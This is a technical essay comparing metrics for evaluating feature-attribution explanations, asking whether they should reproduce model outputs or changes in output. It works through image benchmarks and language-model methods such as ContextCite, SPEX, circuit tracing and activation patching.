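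Dividing the error by the change in output makes sense only for an anchored surrogate. For f = 50 + 3a − 2b, the surrogate with the wrong intercept of 40 is off by 10 at every input. If the output changes by 0.01, the surrogate's relative error is about 1,000, even though its slopes are correct. Relative correctness is therefore a measure for the difference target, although it was developed from a metric for outputs.

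### The Salicon experiment

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested both scores on a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, which they fine-tuned on Salicon, a set of photographs with records of where people looked. They explained 50 test images and drew 50 altered copies of each. Uniform sampling added random noise within a nominal distance of 250. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so switching one pixel from white to black covers roughly that distance. Adversarial sampling stayed within the same limit but followed the gradient to find copies that lowered the class output.

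The comparison includes seven published methods and two trivial maps. The trivial maps are Fake-CAM, which is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, and a centre-biased map, which highlights the middle of every image. In the table, "causal" is the absolute error, and lower scores are better. Grad-CAM, FEM and ML-FEM build their maps from the network's internal feature maps.

| Heat map | Causal, uniform | LRC, uniform | Causal, adversarial | LRC, adversarial |
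|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| ML-FEM | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| FEM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Centre-biased map | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Fake-CAM | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

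Under uniform sampling, the two scores are identical for every map. An error of 1.55 stays at 1.55 after division only if the divisor is about 1. Random noise this small should hardly have changed the output, so η² must have been close to 1, although the paper describes η as a small constant for numerical stability. The score is then the absolute error divided by one plus the change, as in the last column of the made-up example, and it has the same weakness as the absolute error. The perfect rank correlation that the paper reports between the two scores follows from this choice of η, so it isn't evidence that absolute and relative errors would agree if η were small.

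The four scores of 0.00 are also weak evidence that the maps are accurate, because four quite different maps can all be nearly exact if the output hardly changes and each predicts hardly any change. A blank map would probably have scored 0.00 too. Adversarial sampling is more informative because it gives the maps some change to predict. Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad again have the same score and the same standard deviation, as they would if both predicted almost no change. Their score of 0.15 would then be the average change in the output, and the gradient's 0.11 would be a modest improvement on a blank map. This is a guess, because the experiment did not include a blank map.

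Fake-CAM, whose map is 1 at nearly every pixel, had a perfect score on Average Drop but came last on both surrogate scores. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the class output falls, and multiplying by 1 leaves the image unchanged. The surrogate scores treat the map's values as slopes, and Fake-CAM did badly on them mostly because its slopes are too large. If its map were divided by a million, it would predict almost no change and should score about 0.00 under uniform sampling, ahead of FEM. The centre-biased map, which is the same for every photograph, did as well as FEM. The surrogate scores therefore don't reliably detect maps that are unrelated to the image.

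Distance also matters for deletion, a metric that blacks out pixels in order of importance and records the output. Deletion moved the images about 39,000 units for most methods, more than a hundred times as far as the surrogate tests did. Across the seven published methods, its rank correlation with the causal score was 0.43, which is not statistically significant with so few methods.

### Right ranking, wrong units

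Many heat maps come without units. A designer may scale the values to lie between 0 and 1, or report contributions where the metric requires slopes. In the linear model at a = 10 and b = 5, the contributions from zero are (30, −10), and they rank the features in the same order as the slopes (3, −2). Scoring the contributions as slopes, using independent noise with variance 1, gives an infidelity of 27² + 8² = 793, compared with 13 for a blank attribution. An anchored surrogate with slopes (30, −10) has the same score on outputs, and a free intercept would not help because the noise has mean zero, so the attribution fails to reproduce either function values or changes in them.

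Image benchmarks usually avoid this by multiplying each attribution by the constant that gives it the best score, as Yeh and colleagues did. Gevaert and colleagues print the formula for that constant:

β = E[IᵀΦ · Δ(I)] / E[(IᵀΦ)²]

where Δ(I) is the actual drop in output for the perturbation I. For (30, −10), β is 0.11, and the infidelity falls from 793 to 0.9. It doesn't fall to zero because a single multiplier cannot undo the different distances of a and b from the baseline.

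Substituting β back into the definition shows what the benchmark then measures:

rescaled infidelity = E[Δ(I)²] · (1 − ρ²)

The first factor is the score of a blank attribution. The second depends on ρ, a correlation between predicted and actual drops computed without subtracting their averages. Rescaled infidelity therefore doesn't depend on the attribution's size or, because ρ is squared, on its overall sign. An attribution of (−3, 2) has both signs wrong, but β is then −1 and the rescaled infidelity is 0.

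Infidelity was attractive because it tested whether an attribution predicts how much the output changes. With rescaling, the benchmark no longer tests this. Restricting the scaling factor β to positive values would at least let it test whether the attribution predicts the direction of the change.

### Correlation cannot separate the targets

Ancona and colleagues scored Sensitivity-n by the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual drops in the model's output, and Gevaert and colleagues do the same. This correlation doesn't change if the predicted drops are all shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive number.

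A Pearson correlation stays the same when one adds a constant to either variable or multiplies it by a positive number. The output at the explained input, f(x), is the same for every set S. Write U for the summed attributions of a set and x_S for the input with that set removed. Then, for any constant c,

corr(U, f(x) − f(x_S)) = corr(c − U, f(x_S))

The left side is the score for predicted changes, and the right side is the score for the outputs of a surrogate whose value at x is c. The two are equal for every c, so results on this metric cannot support one target over the other.

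Suppose an attribution predicts drops of 1, 2 and 3, and the actual drops are 11, 12 and 13. The infidelity is 100. Rescaling lowers it only to about 14, because a multiplier can't remove a constant error. The correlation is a perfect 1, and a free intercept would also remove the error entirely. Rescaled infidelity thus keeps only one requirement of the difference target, that no perturbation means no change, and correlation doesn't include that requirement.

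When every set of removed features has the same size, correlation also doesn't reveal whether a method has spread a constant evenly over the features. In the linear model with a third, unused feature, the contributions from zero are (30, −10, 0). Adding an equal share of the constant 50 to each gives (46.7, 6.7, 16.7). Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 30, −10 and 0. Both attributions correlate perfectly with these drops, although the second assigns 16.7 points to the unused feature.

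The same limitation affects a recent argument about completeness. *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) notes that several well-regarded methods lack completeness yet perform well on a range of evaluation metrics, and it infers that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Completeness is certainly not sufficient, but good scores are weak evidence that it is unnecessary if they come from rankings or correlations, which do not measure whether the attributions sum to the right total.

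### Directed Prediction Change

Another practical drawback of infidelity is that estimating it takes many random perturbations. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) propose a score that takes less computation. They start from an existing test, Prediction Change, which replaces features with baseline values in order of attribution and records how the output changes at each step. If the attribution is good, the output should fall early when the highest-ranked features are removed first, and late when they are removed last. The score is the area between the output curves for these two orders, with more weight on the early steps.

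This test rewards contributions and can punish correct slopes. In the linear model, a person with a = 8 and a baseline of 10 has a slope of 3 for a. Moving a to the baseline raises the output by 6, and Prediction Change counts that against the attribution. Directed Prediction Change (DPC) corrects for the direction:

DPC at a step = sign of the attribution × sign of the feature's movement × change in output

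When the attribution and the movement have opposite signs, the change is flipped before it enters the curve. (The printed formula takes the sign of the feature's new value. The accompanying text makes clear that the direction of movement is meant, and a baseline of zero would otherwise make every step zero.)

Iselborn and colleagues tested the score on 8,290 home-equity loan records with 20 features and on 77,227 images of skin lesions, using a linear model and a neural network for each. The tests covered seven attribution methods under 4,744 combinations of settings. The linear models provide the clearest check because their gradients describe them exactly. On these models, the gradient did about as well as random numbers under Prediction Change, but much better than the other methods under DPC. A second check compared Integrated Gradients with and without the final multiplication by the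 distance from the baseline. For the neural networks, the version with the multiplication did better under Prediction Change and the version without it did better under DPC, though less clearly on images.

These are good controlled comparisons, but they compare slopes with contributions. Both scores use changes in the output, so a preference for one over the other is not evidence about whether an explanation should reproduce outputs.

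According to the paper, DPC measures the same property as local infidelity (infidelity under small Gaussian noise), but the rank correlations between the two scores support a looser connection. Low infidelity and high DPC are both good, so a negative correlation indicates agreement.

| Model | All methods except LIME | LIME alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Loans, neural network | −0.42 | 0.70 |
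| Skin images, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin images, neural network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

Some disagreement is expected because the two metrics are defined differently. DPC uses only the order and signs of the attributions, so (3, −2) and (300, −0.2) always score the same. It also moves each feature all the way to its baseline, whereas the infidelity test adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A slope that is correct over the short distance can be wrong over the long one. Iselborn and colleagues suggest trying smaller perturbations in future work.

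The paper attributes the two exceptions for LIME to faults in infidelity. One of its arguments concerns settings that penalized the weights so heavily that LIME returned almost all zeros. Infidelity ranked these settings last, while DPC ranked some others below them, and the paper considers DPC's ranking more appropriate. But the infidelity of an all-zero attribution is just the average squared change in output. A setting with a better score therefore predicted the tested changes better than a prediction of no change, and infidelity is supposed to rank it higher.

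They also argue that the infidelity scores lie too close together to separate the settings reliably. For the neural network on skin images, nearly all of LIME's scores fall between about 0.000639 and 0.000641. If the highest of these belong to the nearly blank explanations, even the best settings predicted well under 1% of the squared change. That is plausible, because LIME gives one weight to a whole patch while the noise differs from pixel to pixel. The narrow range may then reflect how LIME actually performs, and a ranking by DPC would hide this.

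This experiment also has mismatched units, because the explanations were for the models' raw scores but the metrics compared them with predicted probabilities. With a logistic output, a probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the raw score, so correct slopes for the raw score overstate small changes in probability by a factor of at least four. Infidelity without rescaling would penalise this overstatement, but DPC would not.

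For the neural network on skin images, DPC needed 40 model runs per explanation (20 steps in each order), compared with 640 for infidelity. Evaluation took 594 seconds on average instead of 4,925, and the median speed-up was nearly tenfold. DPC also gives the same score every time, but infidelity would too if the random perturbations were fixed in advance. DPC's score, though repeatable, tests only the 20 steps taken towards one baseline.

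### Disagreement between metrics

Gevaert and colleagues ran the widest of these comparisons, testing 14 attribution methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. Most of their metrics had low rank correlations with each other. Correlations were much higher between versions of the same metric that hid pixels in different ways. For deletion on ImageNet, hiding pixels with a constant colour and hiding them with a blur gave scores with a correlation of 0.87. They conclude that the metrics measure different properties of a heat map, and that results on one dataset may not hold on another.

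Deletion averages raw outputs, while infidelity and Sensitivity-n use drops in output. This difference can't explain disagreement about how methods rank on a single image, because subtracting f(x) from the outputs doesn't change deletion's ranking, or insertion's. The subtraction can matter when scores are compared across images, as in these correlations, because a confidently classified image starts from a higher output. That could account for part of the low agreement, but the metrics also differ in which pixels they alter and how they combine the results.

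Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) tested the output target more directly in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*. They explained models that are sums of separate effects, so each effect's true contribution is known. For each explainer, they measured how well its contributions added up to the model's output and how closely they matched the true contributions. On seven combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between these two measures ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. An explainer can get the total right with wrong contributions if its errors cancel. For example, if the true contributions are 30 and −10 and the explainer gives 20 and 0, both pairs sum to 20.

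The correlations are rough because each comparison has only four or five explainers, but they are still good evidence against judging an attribution by its total at x, the weak test that Plumb and colleagues rejected in 2018. They are weaker evidence about a surrogate that matches outputs throughout a neighbourhood, because Carmichael and Scheirer obtained contributions from LIME and MAPLE by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. If a model contains the effect z² and z is 1, the correct local line is 2z − 1, but this conversion gives z a contribution of 2 when the true value is 1. The surrogate then fails the comparison even though its slope and nearby outputs are right.

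SHAP came closest to the true contributions on every dataset, often by a wide margin, but this was partly due to the conversion. SHAP reports differences from an average, so Carmichael and Scheirer added back the average of each true contribution, which a user of SHAP would not have.

The need for this step shows that the "true" contributions depend on how the model is written. One can write the linear model as (50 + 3a) + (−2b) or as 3a + (50 − 2b). At a = 10 and b = 5, the contributions are (80, −10) in the first form and (30, 40) in the second. The changes in the contributions from a = 8 and b = 5 are (6, 0) in both forms. For additive models, differences therefore provide a ground truth that doesn't depend on how someone wrote the formula, while whole contributions require a convention for where the constant belongs. The difference target loses this advantage in such benchmarks when features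 interact, because there is then no unique way to divide the difference among them.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments fits the same explainer to both targets and compares what people learn from the results. The Salicon study used only anchored surrogates, and the DPC study compared slopes with contributions. The earlier user studies didn't make this comparison either. The one on house prices varied the model, and the one with birds and frogs varied the method and the perturbations together.

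A direct test would fit two regressions to the same model, inputs and perturbations, one anchored at f(x) and one with a free intercept. The features would have to interact, and the perturbations would have to remove features, because centred noise gives both regressions the same slopes. Participants would see one of the two attributions, with or without its constant, and predict both outputs and changes in output for inputs that neither regression had used. For the product of ten features, the anchored regression would give each feature 0.18 and the free-intercept regression 0.002, a difference large enough for people to notice.

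## How the choice appears in explanations of language models

A language model responds to a prompt by computing a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers who explain its responses assign credit either to parts of the prompt or to parts of the network. They rarely discuss whether that credit should reproduce outputs or changes in output, but the choice is usually clear from their formulas.

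### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates which parts of a prompt led a model to write a given statement. The method splits the prompt's documents into sources, usually sentences. In each run, it keeps each source with probability 1/2, deletes the rest, and records the probability p that the model would still give its original response. After 32 to 256 runs, it uses the lasso to fit a linear surrogate to log(p/(1 − p)), which, unlike p, has no upper or lower limit. ContextCite returns the surrogate's weight for each source and discards its intercept.

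This is a function-value target with a free intercept, since the fit gives no special role to the output for the full prompt. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that a source's score should reflect how much the response would change without it, which is the difference target, and they do not discuss the choice between the two.

Deletions do not average to zero, so the two targets can give different weights. But for ContextCite's perturbations, and leaving out the lasso penalty, the earlier gap formula becomes very simple. Anchoring the surrogate at the full prompt changes every weight by the same amount:

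2(f(x) − b)/(d + 1)

Here d is the number of sources, f(x) is the score for the full prompt, and b is the free surrogate's value there. The ranking of the sources is therefore the same for both targets. One of the paper's examples has 98 sentences. If the free surrogate missed the full prompt's score by 5, anchoring it would move each weight by only about 0.1, but these changes would add up to almost 10. The result is no longer exact with the lasso penalty, which discourages small weights on many sources.

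The paper's tests do not settle whether scores should reproduce outputs or changes in output either. To justify the lasso, the paper reports the surrogate's error on new random deletions, which is a test of outputs. To compare ContextCite with other methods, it deletes the one, three or five top-scoring sources and measures the drop in the response's log-probability. This drop is a change in output, but the test uses only the order of the scores. The paper also computes a rank correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the response's actual probability. Rank correlation is unaffected by offset and scale, so it can test outputs or changes equally well, though it tends to favour weights fitted with a free intercept.

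With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed attention weights, gradients and text similarity on three datasets and two small open models from 2024. This is good evidence that it finds the right sentences, but not that its scores are the right size. Finding the right sentences is enough for some uses, such as locating an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in 85% to 99% of successful attacks, depending on the model and type of attack.

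Discarding the intercept is also reasonable. Suppose a prompt includes an article about France, but the model would name Paris as the capital without it. Deleting sentences from the article barely changes the probability of the answer, so all the weights are close to zero and the intercept reflects what the model learned in training. Dividing the intercept among the sentences would credit the article with knowledge the model already had.

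Repetition causes more trouble, and here the choice of deletions matters far more than the choice of target. Suppose either of two sentences is enough for the model to answer, and the output is 1 when it can answer and 0 when it can't. Without the lasso penalty, a free fit gives each of the two 0.5, and an anchored fit with 98 sentences gives each 0.495. Leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to sources, gives both 0, as occlusion did with the saturating network.

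Later work has taken both approaches. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) aims to recover leave-one-out changes and studies how many model runs are needed to approximate all of them at once. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite's surrogate recursively to conversations between users and AI agents, with 64 model runs per application. It describes its scores as causal effects, although the surrogate still fits outputs rather than changes in outputs.

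### Surrogates with interactions

A linear surrogate cannot represent a phrase such as "never fails", where two negative words have a positive effect together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, add terms for groups of features:

f̂(m) = Σ_k (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

Here m is a list of ones and zeros that records which features are masked, and k is a similar list that picks out a group of features. A group's term is positive or negative depending on whether m has an even or odd number of ones in that group. The empty group's term is a constant. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter and finds them with a technique from error-correcting codes.

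Its main measure is R², computed from the surrogate's errors in predicting the model's output under 10,000 random masks. This is again a test of function values. Film reviews, questions that require several facts (HotpotQA) and questions that require counting or arithmetic (DROP) gave these averages:

| Dataset | Input length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
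| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |

Kang and colleagues say that SHAP's low scores are unsurprising, because Shapley values are meant to sum to the unmasked output, not to be faithful in this sense. The earlier product of three features supports their explanation if the features are three sentences that are all needed to answer a question. The credits are the same as before, and the last two columns average over all eight combinations of present and absent sentences.

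| Surrogate | Credit per sentence | R² | Mean squared error in changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, free intercept | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Linear, anchored | 0.50 | −0.14 | 0.13 |
| Shapley value | 0.33 | −0.90 | 0.21 |
| With interactions | – | 1 | 0 |

Of the three linear surrogates, the free fit has the best R² and the Shapley value the worst, but the free fit also has the largest error in predicted changes from the full prompt, where the anchored fit has the smallest. SHAP's negative scores therefore show that it predicts the outputs for heavily masked prompts badly, which is different from misjudging the effect of removing words from the full prompt. For very long inputs, errors in estimating the Shapley values probably lower SHAP's scores further.

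The surrogate in the last row captures the three-way interaction, so it reproduces every output and every change, and the targets no longer conflict. Its explanation has more than one number per feature, however, and Kang and colleagues concede that reading interactions by hand can be slow.

The SPEX paper also tests changes in output directly. It uses the surrogate to choose the r features whose removal should change the model's output most, then scores the choice by dividing the actual change by the output for the full prompt. The surrogate's constant does not affect which features are chosen. Because of the division, however, adding 10 to every model output would change the score, though not the ranking of methods on any one input. On long inputs, SPEX did better on this test than all methods without interactions, even though it is not fitted to optimise this score.

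For HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues also found that SPEX's interactions overlapped with the sentences that human annotators marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the annotators produced a flat list, while SPEX produces interactions. It adds that researchers have tested SPEX on only a few datasets.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same R² with about a tenth as many. It relies on the observation that when a large group of features matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, capture this pattern well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. Its R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear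 lasso surrogate, and removing the features it chose changed the output over 20% more. Like SPEX, ProxySPEX fits outputs but uses a removal test that measures changes in output, and the paper does not discuss this difference.

Butler and colleagues also apply the method to attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. They define f as the model's accuracy on history questions after the outputs of some heads are set to zero. They wanted to remove heads while keeping accuracy high, which is a question about the values of f. When the same number of heads was kept, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than those chosen by the lasso or the best of 5,000 random selections.

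### Another language model as the surrogate

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed response, which a closed model may not provide. Researchers can study an open model instead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested this on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Every pair of models agreed more closely in their predictions than in how those predictions changed when a sentence was removed. Agreement between attributions fell from 0.451 to 0.168 when single words were removed instead of sentences.

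The paper also found that deletions moved the models' internal states by similar amounts in different models (r² = 0.86), but that the movement in the direction that affects the answer was much less similar (r² = 0.20).

This is probably the clearest recent evidence that a surrogate can match a model's outputs without matching how those outputs change. But it mainly counts against testing agreement on the original prompts alone, because two models with identical scores on both the original and the shortened prompts would also agree on every change from one to the other.

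*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a surrogate model and credits each sentence with a drop in the surrogate's "energy", a score for how well a prompt and response fit together. The attributions are therefore changes in the surrogate, and they may not describe the language model even if the two models' outputs match well.

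### Dividing a value among components

In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each attention head and each MLP (a small network inside a layer) adds a vector to a running total. Apart from a rescaling step, the score for a next token, or logit, is a weighted sum of the entries in the final total. Direct logit attribution therefore divides the logit into a contribution from each component, plus any constants, so it explains a function value.

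*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) divides a logit difference, the score of one answer minus the score of another, among the components of small transformers trained on a problem in number theory. Across 50 of these transformers, the MLP in the last layer contributed 7.5 times as much as individual attention heads. Despite its name, a logit difference is a function value in the sense used here, because both scores come from the same input.

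Attribution graphs extend the idea to steps inside the network. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them. This component represents each internal state as a combination of features, patterns that ideally correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, the method also freezes the attention patterns and the rescaling. This makes the interactions between features linear, as the reader's summary *Paper of the Day* explains. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation, computes the direct effect of each active feature, input token and "error node" on the logits and on other features. Error nodes represent what the replacement fails to reproduce.

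With the biases included, such an account works like 50 + 30 − 10 for the linear model, or like Srinivas and Fleuret's decomposition, which lists biases separately. It needs no second prompt. The error nodes are useful because they show the unexplained part separately instead of attributing it to features. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

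### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching explains a change. As *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes it, a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on an altered one, then reruns the altered prompt with one component's output copied from the clean run. The study of number theory transformers normalises the result:

patching effect = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

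Each term is the model's output in that run. An effect of 1 means the copied activation fully restores the clean output, and 0 means it leaves the output unchanged. A constant added to every output cancels in the numerator and the denominator. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* notes that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task", much as Merrick and Taly treat the baseline as part of the question.

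Suppose a language model gives Paris a logit of 10 after "The capital of France is" and 6 after "The capital of Italy is". An MLP raises the logit of every capital city whenever the next word should be a capital, and an attention head responds to the country.

| Component | France prompt | Italy prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Attention head | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
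| Logit of Paris | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The MLP accounts for most of the logit's value but none of the difference between the France and Italy runs. Copying the head's output from the France run into the Italy run raises the logit from 6 to 10, a normalized effect of 1, while copying the MLP's output does not change the logit.

In the direct attribution, the MLP contributes 6 of the 10 points in the Paris logit on the France prompt. This contribution doesn't explain why the model prefers Paris to Rome, because the MLP also raises the Rome logit by 6. Attributing the difference between the two logits would give the MLP zero, even on the single prompt.

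From patching, she can conclude that the head accounts for the whole change in the logit between these two prompts, but not that the MLP is unimportant. If the altered prompt were "The French word for bread is" and the MLP added nothing there, patching the MLP would restore 6 points. Setting the MLP's output to zero on the France prompt would also lower the logit by 6. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the measured performance of a circuit (a set of components meant to explain a behaviour) depends on how the components outside it are removed.

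An attribution graph supports a claim about direct effects in the replacement model, with attention held fixed. To claim that the original model depends on a feature in the same way, a researcher has to change that feature and observe how the output changes. The *circuit-tracer* library provides these interventions as a separate step.

### Comparisons of the methods

Patching every component separately can take a very large number of runs. Attribution patching instead estimates the effects from slopes, which *For What Reason?* (2026) describes as a first-order approximation around one run. The estimate for a component is the slope of the output with respect to the component's activation, multiplied by the difference in that activation between the two runs. Like an input feature's contribution calculated from a local slope, this estimate can be inaccurate when the slope changes between the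 two activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* mentions saturated attention, where a head already puts almost all its weight on one token and small changes have little effect.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the estimate with actual patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7. In π0.5, when the directions in the instruction were changed, patching gave a negative effect, but the estimate was positive and larger than for any other type of change. Both methods are meant to reproduce a difference, so this failure comes from using a slope, not from the choice of target.

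*reward-lens* (2026) compares the two targets most directly. It studies reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. For 64 attention and MLP components, it compared the size of each component's contribution to the score with the size of its patching effect. On one pair of responses rated for correctness by the model ArmoRM, the rank correlation was 0.125, which is not statistically significant. In another model, MLPs in late layers made the largest contributions but had almost no patching effect. The components with the largest patching effects were in early layers, and their contributions were unremarkable.

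The paper concludes that attribution is useful for exploration but cannot replace patching for causal claims. That advice is sound, but the evidence is limited. The comparison uses one pair of responses for each quality rated, and the ordinary correlation for the ArmoRM pair was 0.42, which the paper attributes to a few extreme components.

The comparison also changes two things at once. Direct attribution divides a value instead of measuring a difference, as patching does, and it leaves out effects that pass through later components. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that measuring these indirect effects requires interventions such as patching. The late MLPs may make the same large contribution to both responses, like the MLP in the example. The early components may matter mainly because later ones use their output, and direct attribution would then miss them even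 if it compared two inputs.

Measuring the direct effect of the late MLPs could distinguish between these explanations. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) isolates a component's direct effect by subtracting its output in one run from the final total and adding its output from the other run. If the late MLPs had little effect by this measure too, their contributions would be nearly the same for both responses, and the choice of target would explain why they dominate one account and are absent from the other. If their direct effect were large, a later part of the network or an opposing indirect effect would have to be cancelling it.
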